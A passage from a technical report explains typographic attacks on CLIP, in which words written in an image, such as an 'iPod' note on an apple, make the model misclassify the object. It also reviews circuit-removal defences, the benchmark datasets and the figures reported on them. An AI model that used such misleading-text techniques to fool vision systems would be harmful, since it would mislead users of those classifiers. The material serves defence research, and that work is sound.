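# Adversarial text attacks on CLIP, and whether removing circuits reduces their success

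## How CLIP classifies images, and what a circuit is

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network, released by OpenAI in 2021, that scores how well a caption fits an image. Developers have used it to sort photographs, search image collections by typed description, steer image generators, and process images for larger models that answer questions about pictures. If an apple has a paper label reading "iPod" taped to it, CLIP may classify the apple as an iPod. Researchers call this a typographic attack, in which someone places a misleading word in an image and the model classifies the image by the word instead of the object.

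Several groups have tried to make CLIP less vulnerable to adversarial text by finding the parts of its image encoder that process text in images and stopping those parts from affecting the answer. To judge whether this works, we need to know how CLIP classifies an image and what the researchers disable.

### Two encoders and one score

CLIP consists of two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and the text encoder does the same for a caption. A final linear step maps both vectors into a shared space, where CLIP rescales each to length 1 to produce the embeddings. The similarity of a picture and a caption is the dot product of their embeddings, which equals the cosine of the angle between them because both have length 1.

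Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two encoders together on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. They had first tried to make a network predict each caption word by word, which learned slowly. So they switched to an easier task: take a batch of $N$ images and their $N$ captions, shuffle them in effect, and match each image to its own caption. Write $x_i$ for the embedding of image $i$, $y_j$ for the embedding of caption $j$, and $s_{ij} = x_i \cdot y_j$ for their similarity. Training minimises

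$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\lambda s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{\lambda s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{\lambda s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{\lambda s_{ji}}}\right].$$

The first term compares image $i$ with every caption in the batch, and the second compares caption $i$ with every image. Both terms shrink as the true pair's similarity rises and the false pairs' similarities fall. The batches held 32,768 pairs, so each image had one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones. The network learns the scale $\lambda$ along with its other parameters. It started at about 14, and Radford and colleagues capped it at 100 because training became unstable above that.

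This objective rewards reading words as well as recognising objects. If a photograph shows a shop sign and the caption contains the shop's name, reading the sign lowers the loss. Radford and colleagues list optical character recognition among the abilities CLIP learned this way.

To classify an image, CLIP needs no further training. The user writes one caption for each candidate class, usually from a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", and CLIP picks the class whose caption embedding is most similar to the image embedding. This is zero-shot classification. If probabilities are wanted, CLIP multiplies the similarities by $\lambda$ and passes them through a softmax, which exponentiates each number and divides by the total:

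$$p(\text{class } c) = \frac{e^{\lambda s_c}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\lambda s_{c'}}}.$$

In an example with invented figures, a photograph of a labelled apple has a similarity of 0.28 to the "apple" caption and 0.31 to the "iPod" caption. Multiplying by the scale of 100 gives 28 and 31. The probabilities depend only on the gap of 3, so the odds in favour of "iPod" are $e^{3} \approx 20.1$ to 1, and it receives $20.1/21.1$, or about 95%. At the scale where training started, the same similarities would have given "iPod" only 61%. The higher scale doesn't change which caption wins, but it turns a small difference in similarity into a large difference in probability.

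A similarly small change can defeat the attack. If an intervention lowers the "iPod" similarity by 0.05 and leaves "apple" unchanged, the scores become 28 for "apple" and 26 for "iPod", and "apple" wins with a probability of about 88%. A defence therefore only has to lower the similarity to the written word by a few hundredths, not erase the word from the embedding, provided it doesn't also lower the scores of objects that really are in the image.

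### Inside the image encoder

Radford and colleagues trained five ResNets, which are convolutional networks, and three vision transformers as CLIP's image encoders. The experiments on removing circuits cover both kinds.

A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across its input. Each filter produces a channel, which is a map with one number, called an activation, for each position. The activation is high where the filter's pattern occurs. In early layers the patterns are edges and curves, and in deeper layers some channels respond to whole categories of objects. "Neuron" often means an entire channel in papers on these networks, and it has that meaning in the first experiment on removing a text circuit from CLIP.

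The vision transformer has a different design, which comes from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* by Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020). It first cuts the image into squares. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into squares of 16 by 16, yields 196. A linear map turns each square into a vector, and the network adds a second vector that encodes the square's position, producing a patch token. The network then puts one extra vector in front of the patch tokens. This is the class token, which represents no part of the image and starts with the same learned values every time. CLIP's final embedding is a linear map of only the class token's final state, so any information the embedding contains about the image must reach the class token as it passes through the layers.

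Attention heads carry that information. Each layer has several of them working in parallel: 12 heads in each of 12 layers in the Base size, 16 heads in each of 24 layers in the Large. For the class token (position 0), a head computes a weight for every position $j$, including position 0 itself, and adds up what it finds there:

$$A_{0j} = \frac{\exp(q_0 \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m}\exp(q_0 \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_0 = \sum_{j} A_{0j}\, v_j.$$

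The vectors $q$, $k$ and $v$ (query, key and value) are learned linear functions of each position's current state, and $d$ is the size of the query and key vectors. The weights $A_{0j}$ sum to 1. When a head puts most of its weight on the patches that show a word, most of what it passes to the class token comes from those patches. After the attention heads, each layer applies a small two-layer network, the MLP, to every position separately.

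Heads and MLPs never overwrite a position's state. They add to it, and this running sum is the residual stream. The addition has a very convenient consequence, which Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, worked out. Leaving aside a normalisation step, the image embedding before rescaling is a plain sum:

$$P z_0^{\text{start}} + \sum_{\text{layers, heads}} P\, o_0^{\ell,h} + \sum_{\text{layers}} P\, m_0^{\ell},$$

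where $P$ is the final linear map, $z_0^{\text{start}}$ the class token's initial state, and $m_0^\ell$ the MLP's addition in layer $\ell$. Each head's term is itself a sum over positions. So one can take the dot product of a single head's term with the "iPod" caption and read off roughly how much that head, or that head at that patch, adds to the score.

Gandelsman and colleagues used the sum to find which terms matter. They replaced the direct contributions of all the MLPs with their averages over the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Zero-shot accuracy fell by only 1 to 3 percentage points in three model sizes. Replacing the direct contributions of every attention layer except the last four in the same way also had little effect. Most of the direct contribution to the embedding therefore comes from late attention heads, and some of these have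 recognisable specialities. For one head in the Large model, the descriptions that best fitted its output were "A photo with the letter V" and the same phrase with F, D, T and X.

That label is some evidence that the head causes typographic errors, but it doesn't prove it. A component with a small direct contribution can also do harm, because a later head can pick up what an early head adds to the stream and pass it on. The sum ignores such indirect effects. To measure a component's full effect on the answer, we have to change the component and run the network. Gandelsman and colleagues did this for a different problem, using Waterbirds, a test in which the background misleads the classifier about the type of bird. Removing the heads they associated with the misleading cue raised accuracy on the worst-classified group of images from 48% to 73%.

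### Circuits and how researchers remove them

In this field, calling something a "circuit" originally required an explanation of how its parts produce the result. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues looked for meaningful algorithms in the connections between neurons. One of their examples is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cars and gets its strongest inputs from neurons for wheels, windows and car bodies.

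Work on CLIP uses looser definitions. *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network that builds an intermediate representation from the input, which later affects the output. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for a set of attention heads, with no connections specified. Both uses fit a broader definition of a circuit as a subset of a network's units, with or without their connections, that carries out an identifiable computation. When a circuit is only a list of heads, nobody has traced its algorithm, so the evidence that the heads carry out such a computation has to come from intervention.

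Pruning usually means permanently deleting weights from a model, mostly to make it smaller or faster. Rajaram and colleagues use "circuit pruning" to mean an intervention that happens while the network runs and leaves the weights unchanged. They pass the image through once and record the activations. Then they pass it through again, setting every channel in the circuit to zero and every other channel in the same layers to its recorded value. Deleting the weights would have a different result, because the disturbance would then spread to later channels outside the circuit. Their "edge pruning" is a milder version of circuit pruning that cuts only the links between the circuit's first two layers.

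Full zero ablation replaces a unit's whole output with zero at all positions. For an attention head, this is equivalent to deleting its output weights. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) use it on larger vision-language models in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*. Hufe and colleagues use "ablation" more narrowly. They set each circuit head's contribution to the class token to zero, while the patch tokens still receive the head's output. Deleting weights could not achieve this, because a head applies the same weights at every position.

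Another method is mean-ablation, used by Gandelsman and colleagues, which replaces a unit's output with its average output. The choice between mean-ablation and zeroing can matter. If a head adds roughly the same vector for every image, later layers may depend on that constant, and zeroing the head removes it along with the part that varies.

Attention reweighting leaves the head running and changes where its input comes from. A number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 fixes how much the class token attends to itself, and the patches share the remainder in their old proportions:

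$$A'_{00} = \alpha, \qquad A'_{0j} = (1-\alpha)\,\frac{A_{0j}}{\sum_{m \geq 1} A_{0m}} \quad (j \geq 1).$$

Say a head gives 0.2 of its attention to the class token, 0.6 to the patches with the word, and 0.2 to the other patches (invented figures again). With $\alpha = 0.8$, the word's patches drop to 0.15 and the others to 0.05. With $\alpha = 1$, the head brings in nothing from the image. It still outputs the class token's own value vector, which is how this operation differs from zeroing the head. Hufe and colleagues moved $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 to test cause and effect, while Liu and colleagues fix it at 1 and use it as their defence for classification. The operation requires a class token, which many larger vision-language models lack, so Liu and colleagues use zero ablation on those models.

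In the rest of this report, "circuit removal" refers to all of these run-time operations, but their results are not interchangeable. For example, a set of heads that is safe to silence at the class token may not be safe to silence everywhere.

### Two ways in for adversarial text, and how to count the damage

CLIP scores an image against a caption, so an attacker can tamper with either. A typographic attack puts a word in the picture, which changes the image embedding. A text-encoder attack alters the caption or prompt and leaves the picture alone. CLIP's accuracy depends on how the captions are worded even without an attack. Radford and colleagues raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points by writing "A photo of a {label}." instead of the bare label, and by another 3.5 points by averaging over 80 such templates. Removing a circuit from the image encoder doesn't change the caption embeddings,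 so it cannot directly repair a tampered prompt.

For typographic attacks, three measures do most of the work. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images that the model classifies correctly, and it shows what a defence costs. Attacked accuracy is the share of attacked images that the model still assigns to their true object. The attack success rate is the share of attacked images that it assigns to the attacker's word. (Liu and colleagues call the last two "object classification accuracy" and "text confusion rate".)

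Attacked accuracy and attack success rate add up to 100% when there are only two captions to choose from, such as a red and a green traffic light, one true and the other written on the picture. With more captions, the total can be lower because the model can choose one that is neither true nor the attacker's. Liu and colleagues tested an undefended CLIP model of the Base size on RTA-100, a set of 1,000 attacked images in 100 categories. It classified 56.3% of the images correctly and 30.8% as the attacker's word, leaving 12.9% in other classes. On Disentangling, a smaller set of everyday objects with sticky notes in 19 categories, the figures were 52.2% and 44.4%, leaving 3.4%, probably partly because there were fewer wrong captions to choose from.

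A lower attack success rate is therefore weak evidence by itself that a defence works. A defence could cut the rate by ten percentage points but raise attacked accuracy by only two, if the model moved the other eight points' worth of images from the attacker's class to another wrong class. A model so damaged that it guesses at random among 100 classes would have an attack success rate of about 1%. Attacked accuracy should also be reported with clean accuracy, because the model would have misclassified some of the attacked images even without the added word.

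## How words written in an image change CLIP's answer

Alec Radford, who developed CLIP at OpenAI, was the first to notice that it was learning to read. When the team found that CLIP was using written text to classify images, he proposed studying typographic attacks. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, March 2021) reported the results as part of a study of what CLIP's individual neurons respond to.

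### Neurons for a thing and its name

The study used a ResNet version of CLIP called RN50x4, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Some of the model's neurons respond to one concept in several forms. Goh and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to pictures of Spider-Man and to the word "spider". Another neuron responds to money. Adding several dollar signs to a picture of a poodle activated that neuron, and CLIP classified the dog as a piggy bank. So the text in an attack doesn't have to name the wrong class, as long as the network associates the text with that class.

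The best-known example is an apple that CLIP classified as an iPod because of a handwritten note. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* includes a more extreme example, an image of a meerkat with the word "iPod" overlaid eight times. CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. Weasel, hamster and mongoose were also among the top six classes, so the embedding still contained some information about the animal. If these probabilities come from a softmax with a scale of 100, the odds of roughly 480 to 1 correspond to a gap of only $\ln(480)/100 \approx 0.06$ between the image's similarity to "iPod" and its similarity to "meerkat".

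Chelsea Voss, a member of the team, confirmed the attacks on both zero-shot classification and linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activations while the network itself stays unchanged. Linear probes don't use CLIP's text encoder, so the failure can't come only from matching a word in the picture to the same word in a caption. The added text changes how CLIP represents the image.

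### Why captions teach CLIP to read

Being able to read often makes it much easier for a network to match an image to its caption. Suppose a training batch contains 50 photographs of wine bottles, each with a caption that names the vineyard. A network that recognises bottles but can't read has to spread its probability evenly over the 50 captions. The right one gets 1/50, so the image's term in the loss is $-\ln(1/50) \approx 3.9$. A network that can read the labels can bring that term close to zero. Batches as large as CLIP's will often contain several similar objects that can be told apart only by the writing on them.

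The loss also doesn't depend on how the network matches an image to its caption. Captions containing "iPod" accompany photographs of iPods and of the word "iPod", so training moves both kinds of image towards the same region of the embedding space. A neuron that responds to both is a natural result. The network would learn to give writing less weight only if the writing often contradicted the caption, which is presumably rare on the web, where most labels are on the things they name. The Decoder reported that OpenAI also attributed the weakness to training on text and images together.

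If this explanation is right, CLIP models should recognize written words better when their training images contain more useful text. Hufe and colleagues found limited evidence for this in two medical versions of CLIP. Linear probes for a written word performed better in the model for X-rays than in the model for skin lesions. The researchers suggest this may be because X-ray images often contain printed letters, such as an "R" marker. They compared only two models, which also differ in other ways.

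### From the patches to the embedding

Hufe and colleagues measured where in a vision transformer information about a written word passes from the patch tokens to the class token. They wrote a wrong label on each image in ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. At every layer, they trained two linear probes on the class token, one to predict the object and one to predict the written word.

The object probe improved gradually from layer to layer. The word probe did badly in the early layers, improved abruptly in the second half of the network, and exceeded 99% accuracy at the last layer in all five model sizes. Attention blocks raised the accuracy of both probes, while MLPs tended to lower it. So attention brings the word into the class token late, when much of the information about the object is already there. It may therefore be possible to block the word and keep the object.

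To reach 99%, the probe has to distinguish the written word "goose" from a picture of a goose, because the words and the objects come from the same set of classes. The class token seems to keep the two distinct enough for a trained classifier to separate them, but CLIP's comparison with captions doesn't seem to use the distinction. The probe may, however, rely on the look of the overlays. Hufe and colleagues saw this in a related classifier that they trained to separate attacked images from clean ones. It separated them perfectly, but it still classified many original images with real-world writing in them as text-free.

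No single head seems to pick up every word. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) traced two attacks through the Base model. One image showed a boar beside a neon sign reading "cauliflower", and the other showed a melon with a sticker reading "pot". One head in layer 10 picked up "cauliflower" but missed "pot". A head in layer 11 covered "pot" accurately but "cauliflower" only in part.

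The last step is simple algebra. Let $x$ be the image embedding before rescaling, and let $w$ be the change in it when someone adds the word. Let $y_o$ and $y_a$ be the caption embeddings for the true object and the attacker's word. Rescaling divides both scores by the same length, so it doesn't affect which is higher, and the attacker's caption beats the true one when

$$w \cdot (y_a - y_o) \;>\; x \cdot (y_o - y_a).$$

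The left-hand side of the inequality is how much the added word favours the attacker's caption over the true one. The right-hand side is the true caption's lead on the clean picture. An attack can therefore succeed because the word has a strong effect or because CLIP barely recognised the object without it. It can only succeed, though, if the user's list of candidate captions includes the class the word names, or one that CLIP associates with it.

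### How researchers built the test sets

Most of the evidence on defences comes from a handful of image collections. Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau published Disentangling in 2022. PAINT (Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) and RTA-100 (Azuma and Matsui, 2023) both come from papers that also proposed a defence. The largest collection of real photographs is SCAM. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, give these counts:

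| Test set | Images | Objects | Attack words |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAINT | 110 | 89 | 87 |
| Disentangling | 180 | 20 | 8 |
| RTA-100 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| SCAM | 1,162 | 660 | 206 |

In all four, the usual attack is a word on a sticky note, but descriptions of RTA-100 conflict. Hufe and colleagues describe it as 1,000 handcrafted attacks on Post-it notes, and Westerhoff and colleagues also call it a real-world dataset. In their label-free paper, Liu and colleagues call it a mixture of real and synthetic images from a dozen other datasets.

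Disentangling has 180 images, but its 20 objects and eight words make only 160 combinations. The other 20 images are probably one photograph of each object without an attack word, and the published results support this guess. Liu and colleagues' earlier, training-free paper reports accuracies for five undefended models that fit a total of 180 images, such as 52.2% for the Base model, or 94 out of 180. The label-free paper gives the same model 46.2%, which fits 74 out of 160. Each of the five models has 19 or 20 more correct answers on the larger set, so CLIP got almost all of the extra 20 images right. If those images have no attack word, the lower figures are the better measure of accuracy under attack.

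The small sets also give imprecise accuracy estimates. The PAINT set has 110 images, so at an accuracy near 50% the 95% margin of error is about 9 percentage points, too large to rank models that differ by five points.

Researchers can build larger datasets by adding the text digitally. For ImageNet-100-typo, Hufe and colleagues typed a wrong label at a random position on each image, in Times New Roman, Georgia or Arial. They made similar versions of a food dataset and an aircraft dataset. Liu and colleagues wanted text that looked like part of the scene, so they used an image-editing model, Qwen-Image-Edit, to add the name of a randomly chosen wrong class next to the object in each of 5,000 ImageNet-100 pictures. The text takes one of seven forms: a neon sign, comic speech balloon, street sign, billboard, engraved metal plate, sculpted 3D lettering or watermark. The dataset is called IN-100-Text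 in the training-free paper and ImageNet-100-Text-D in the label-free paper. Liu and colleagues found that the edit noticeably changed 16.3% of the pixels on average (median 11.5%). The editing model occasionally misspells a word, which probably weakens some of the attacks.

The first experiment on removing a circuit used none of these sets, because Rajaram and colleagues made their own images of traffic lights.

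SCAM is the most carefully controlled of the photographed sets. Nine people, each using a different phone, photographed objects in homes, shops and streets beside sticky notes with handwritten English words unrelated to the objects. Some of the words matter for driving, such as "pedestrian" and "no left turn". Westerhoff and colleagues then made two more versions of every picture. In NoSCAM, they painted over the writing with the colour of the note. In SynthSCAM, they typed the same word back onto the blank note in a standard font, matching the colour of the ink. NoSCAM removes only the word, so any loss of accuracy between NoSCAM and SCAM must come from the writing, not the note.

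### How vulnerable current models are

Westerhoff and colleagues tested 99 CLIP-style models on the three versions. Each model chose between two captions, one naming the true object and the other containing the attack word. On average, accuracy was about 26 percentage points lower on SCAM than on NoSCAM.

OpenAI's original models did much worse. The Large model's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 40.1%, and that of the version that takes larger images fell from 99.2% to 33.9%. Random guessing between the two captions would score 50%. Both models chose the handwritten word over the object in most of the photographs, for attack success rates of about 60% and 66%.

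The two-caption format makes the clean test very easy, because a model only has to tell a clock from, say, a taxi. Even a mediocre classifier can score 99% on NoSCAM. The 2026 studies use longer lists of classes, which is closer to how people use CLIP. Liu and colleagues tested five widely used, undefended CLIP models trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of web images with captions. The models' average accuracy was 81.5% on clean ImageNet-100 images and between 45.6% and 57.7% on the four attacked sets.

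### Are larger models safer?

The same five models share their training data, so they are a good test of whether size helps. The table lists them from smallest to largest, with the patch size after the slash. The SCAM column comes from Westerhoff and colleagues, and the other figures come from the label-free paper by Liu and colleagues. All figures are percentages of images classified correctly without any defence.

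| Model | ImageNet-100, clean | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | ImageNet-100-Text-D | SCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 74.8 | 56.4 | 46.2 | 59.1 | 54.6 | 69.2 |
| ViT-L/14 | 79.9 | 54.6 | 46.2 | 60.9 | 58.2 | 62.5 |
| ViT-H/14 | 83.8 | 53.4 | 39.4 | 50.9 | 56.6 | 63.0 |
| ViT-g/14 | 83.8 | 50.2 | 53.8 | 54.5 | 56.9 | 61.9 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 85.4 | 60.9 | 42.5 | 50.0 | 62.4 | 70.9 |

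Accuracy on clean images rises by more than ten points from the smallest model to the largest, but accuracy on attacked images does not rise steadily with model size. The largest model is the most accurate on the three bigger attacked sets, but it beats the smallest by less than two points on SCAM and is the least accurate on PAINT. On RTA-100 and SCAM, the three models in between are less accurate than the smallest.

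The attack success rate is a clearer measure, because a model doesn't score better on it just by recognising objects better in general. On RTA-100, Liu and colleagues found that the share of images labelled with the written word rose from 30.8% for ViT-B/16 to 39.0%, 42.0% and 45.8% for the next three models, then fell to 32.5% for the largest. With 1,000 images, the rise is far too large to be chance.

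Comparing the same pictures with and without a typed word gives a similar result. In tests by Hufe and colleagues, adding the word lowered the five models' accuracy by 27, 28, 30, 37 and 23 points, in order of model size. Westerhoff and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between size and vulnerability across the 99 models they tested on SCAM.

So the claim that larger CLIP models are safer doesn't hold up. Becoming a better image classifier seems to involve becoming a better reader too, and one can cancel out the other. (Chat models that answer questions about pictures are a different case, since a larger language model can compensate for some of the image encoder's mistakes.)

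### Training data, patch size and the text itself

Training data makes a much bigger difference than size. Westerhoff and colleagues compared ten versions of ViT-B/16 from OpenCLIP, a project that trains open copies of CLIP. The versions were trained in the same way on different datasets, and their accuracy on SCAM ranged from 68.4% to 91.8%.

Several of these collections are subsets of one pool of web images, CommonPool, and differ only in how the curators filtered it. The model trained on the unfiltered pool scored 88.7%. Keeping only pairs whose captions overlapped with ImageNet's class names gave the best score of the ten, 91.8%. Keeping only pairs that OpenAI's Large CLIP model scored as good matches gave 71.2%. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that this filter seems to pass the vulnerability on. A likely reason is that CLIP gives an image a high score when the caption's words are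 written in it, so the filter selects pairs that train the new model to read text in images.

Some models, though, may score high because they have learned less and can't yet read well. The model trained on the smaller version of the DataComp collection scored 80.1%, and the one trained on the larger version only 68.4%. SCAM's clean test is too easy to reveal what else a model hasn't learned, so a high score on SCAM doesn't prove that a training set produces a good model that also resists attacks. The choice of data matters just as much for the Large architecture. OpenAI's model scored 40.1% on SCAM, the one trained on LAION-2B 62.5%, and one trained on a larger CommonPool collection 74.7%. OpenAI's model and the CommonPool model both scored above 99% on NoSCAM.

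The network's design has a smaller effect. OpenAI's vision transformers averaged 43.6% on SCAM, and its ResNets averaged 35.8%. Among models trained on another shared dataset, those using SigLIP, a variant of CLIP with a different training loss, averaged 75.8%, compared with 69.0% for ordinary CLIP.

Smaller patches tend to make a model more vulnerable. In the fairest comparison, between the two Base models trained on LAION-2B, the one with 32-by-32-pixel patches scored 74.7% and the one with 16-by-16-pixel patches scored 69.2%. The model with the larger patches also scored higher than the largest model in the table above. OpenAI's two Large models fit the same pattern. Both use 14-by-14-pixel patches, but the one that takes images of 336 pixels a side instead of 224 splits the same note into more patches, and its accuracy is six points lower. Smaller patches probably preserve the shapes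 of letters better, but these comparisons don't test that explanation directly.

Averaged over all 99 models, accuracy on SCAM also fell as the sticky note took up more of the picture. This fits the inequality above, since a larger word covers more patches and should change the embedding more. But Westerhoff and colleagues didn't vary the size of the note on its own. In pictures with a large note, the object may also be smaller or less visible, which would narrow the true caption's lead.

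Typed words fool CLIP more often than handwritten ones. Accuracy fell by an average of 36 points on SynthSCAM, which uses typed words, and 26 points on SCAM, which uses handwritten ones. Westerhoff and colleagues compared the two kinds of attack picture by picture for the models that scored above 90% on clean images. On average, the handwritten word fooled a model on 359 pictures, and the typed word also fooled it on 341 of those. The typed word fooled it on another 154 pictures where the handwritten word had failed.

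They conclude that synthetic attacks closely mirror real ones and can reliably stand in for them. That is fair for which pictures are vulnerable, because handwritten attacks rarely succeed on pictures where typed ones fail. It is less accurate for how often attacks succeed. By these counts, typed attacks succeeded on 43% of pictures and handwritten ones on 31%. Results on synthetic sets such as ImageNet-100-typo may therefore overstate how often a handwritten note would fool the same model.

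## Removing a circuit of text-reading neurons

If some neurons in an image classifier respond to writing, an obvious defence is to find them and switch them off. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues tried this on a small classifier they had deliberately trained to rely on text, in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022). Rajaram and colleagues later tried a related idea on CLIP.

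### Deleting neurons labelled as text detectors

Hernandez and colleagues built a tool called MILAN that writes a short description of what a neuron responds to. For each neuron, it collects the 15 images that activate the neuron most and marks the regions where the activation is in the top 1%. It then searches for the description $d$ that maximises

$$\log p(d \mid E) - 0.2\,\log p(d),$$

where $E$ stands for the marked regions. The first term is high if a person would be likely to describe those regions as $d$. The second term penalises descriptions that people would give to almost any neuron. MILAN's estimates of both probabilities come from about 60,000 descriptions that people wrote for 20,000 neurons in seven vision models.

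To test whether such descriptions are useful for editing a network, Hernandez and colleagues made a dataset in which reading is a useful shortcut. It has ten ImageNet classes with 1,000 training images each, and half of those images have the correct class name typed in the top-left corner. In the test images, the typed name is random and so usually wrong. They trained ResNet18, a small convolutional network, from scratch on this data. It classified 58.8% of the test images correctly, compared with 69.9% on data without the misleading names.

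Hernandez and colleagues examined 1,024 neurons, and MILAN's descriptions of 300 of them contained "text", "word" or "letter". They removed each of these 300 neurons on its own and measured how much accuracy fell on held-out images like the training images. Then they deleted the neurons one after another, starting with those whose removal had reduced accuracy least. Deleting 13 of them raised accuracy on the misleading test images by 4.9 points, which closes a little under half of the gap. Applying the same procedure to all the neurons, instead of only the text neurons, raised accuracy by less than one point. So the descriptions identified neurons that were causing errors.

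Hernandez and colleagues chose to delete 13 neurons based on accuracy on the misleading images, which a defender wouldn't have in advance. If they had used only the ordinary held-out images to decide when to stop, they would have deleted eight neurons and gained 3.1 points.

The network in this experiment had learned ten words that always appeared in the same corner, which is a much narrower kind of reading than CLIP's. MILAN also describes neurons one at a time, so it gives no information about whether one text neuron feeds another. (Rajaram and colleagues describe the earlier method as ablating every unit that appears to recognise text. In fact the best result came from deleting 13 of the 300.)

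### Cross-Layer Attribution

Rajaram and colleagues presented Cross-Layer Attribution (CLA), an alternative to describing neurons, at a NeurIPS workshop in 2023. The user supplies a few dozen images that share a concept, and the method looks for neurons that influence one another on those images.

CLA gives a score to every pair of neurons in adjacent layers. Let $a_m(x)$ be the activation of neuron $m$ on image $x$, and let $b_n(x)$ be the activation map of neuron $n$ in the next layer. The score is an average over the set $X$ of example images:

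$$s_{mn} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} |a_m(x)| \cdot \frac{\partial \lVert b_n(x) \rVert_2}{\partial a_m(x)}.$$

The first factor is how strongly neuron $m$ responds. The second is how much the overall size of neuron $n$'s map would change if $m$'s activation rose slightly. A neuron with an activation of 8 and a gradient of 0.1 scores 0.8, while a neuron with an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.9 scores 1.8. CLA therefore selects the second neuron, although it is a quarter as active.

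When the activation is positive, this product estimates how much setting $m$ to zero would shrink $n$'s map. The estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same as the activation falls to zero, which it usually doesn't, so it can be wrong for large activations. A neuron that suppresses $n$ has a negative gradient and therefore a negative score. CLA keeps only the highest scores, so a CLA circuit should contain mostly neurons that excite one another.

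To turn the scores into a circuit, the user fixes the number of neurons per layer, $k$. CLA starts with the $k$ neurons in the first layer that have the highest total score across the whole next layer. In each later layer, it chooses the $k$ neurons with the highest total score across the neurons chosen in the previous layer. It then sweeps backward, re-choosing each layer's neurons by their effect on the chosen neurons in the next layer. It alternates forward and backward sweeps until the circuit stops changing.

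The sweeps matter because the starting guess favours neurons with a broad influence. Suppose the first layer has neurons A and B, the next layer has C, D and E, and $k$ is 1 (the scores are invented):

| | C | D | E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| B | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 2.7 |

CLA starts with A, which has the higher total because it affects every neuron a little. The forward sweep from A selects D. The backward sweep then selects B, which contributes more to D than A does (2.5 versus 1.2). The next forward sweep from B selects D again, so the circuit settles on B and D.

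To check CLA, Rajaram and colleagues ran it on InceptionV1 with $k = 5$ and 100 photographs of cars. Olah and colleagues had already traced a car circuit in that model by hand, and CLA recovered all four of its neurons, along with others that also respond to cars.

On their poster, Rajaram and colleagues note that every CLA circuit has the same dense shape, with a set number of neurons per layer, and that the method needs a well-defined set of input images. Another weakness is that the score uses only images that contain the concept. A neuron that is active and influential on every photograph will therefore score well on images of text, even if it has nothing to do with reading. Averaging over varied backgrounds should exclude neurons for particular objects, but it won't exclude general-purpose ones.

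### Edge pruning and circuit pruning

Once CLA has found a circuit, there are two ways to disable it. For example, a circuit might span two layers of three neurons each, with the middle neuron in each layer responding to text. For one image, the first layer's activations are (3, 5, 2) and the second layer's are (4, 6, 1). These numbers are invented, and each stands for a neuron's whole activation map.

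Edge pruning has five steps:

1. Run the network normally and record these clean activations.
2. Run it again and set the first layer's text neuron to zero, which gives (3, 0, 2).
3. Compute the second layer from the altered first layer. Say this gives (3.5, 1, 1.2).
4. Put the clean values back for the second layer's neurons that are outside the circuit, which gives (4, 1, 1).
5. Run the rest of the network from there.

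The second text neuron drops from 6 to 1 because it no longer receives input from the first. The remaining 1 comes from neurons outside the circuit.

Circuit pruning also sets the second text neuron to zero in step 4, so the second layer becomes (4, 0, 1). In a longer circuit, it sets the circuit's neurons to zero at every layer.

This has an odd consequence. Write $C_i$ for the circuit's neurons in layer $i$ and $a_{i,c}$ for the clean activation of neuron $c$. After circuit pruning, the activations are

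$$\tilde a_{i,c} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } c \in C_i, \\ a_{i,c} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on changes to the previous layer, so the second layer ends up as (4, 0, 1) whether or not the first was changed. Likewise, in the algorithm as Rajaram and colleagues print it, only the zeros in the circuit's last layer can affect the output. Zeroing that layer's circuit neurons in a single ordinary run would give exactly the same output.

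Networks with shortcut connections, which carry activations around a layer and add them back in later, can be an exception. If a shortcut starts inside the circuit and bypasses its last layer, zeros set in earlier layers can still affect the layers after the circuit. This can't happen if the pruned activations are the outputs of whole blocks, taken after the shortcut has rejoined.

Permanently deleting both text neurons would leave the second layer in the example at (3.5, 0, 1.2), since nothing would restore the other neurons. Deleting only the last layer's text neuron would give (4, 0, 1), the same as circuit pruning. If the algorithm works as printed, a user could therefore apply the defence permanently instead of running every image twice.

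It also changes what a successful result is evidence for. Circuit pruning tests whether a set of neurons in one layer matters, but not whether the circuit's earlier neurons feed into that set, even though CLA used those earlier neurons to choose it. Edge pruning does test a connection, and Rajaram and colleagues used it for their most careful experiment.

### CatFish

Rajaram and colleagues ran that experiment on InceptionV1, not CLIP, and it didn't involve text. They wanted a network whose intermediate concepts they knew, so they built a dataset called CatFish. Each image shows two small pictures from different ImageNet classes on a plain background, and the correct answer is the pair, such as "tabby-pajama". The dataset has ten concepts and 20 pairs, with 3,000 training images per pair. They fine-tuned the network to name the pairs.

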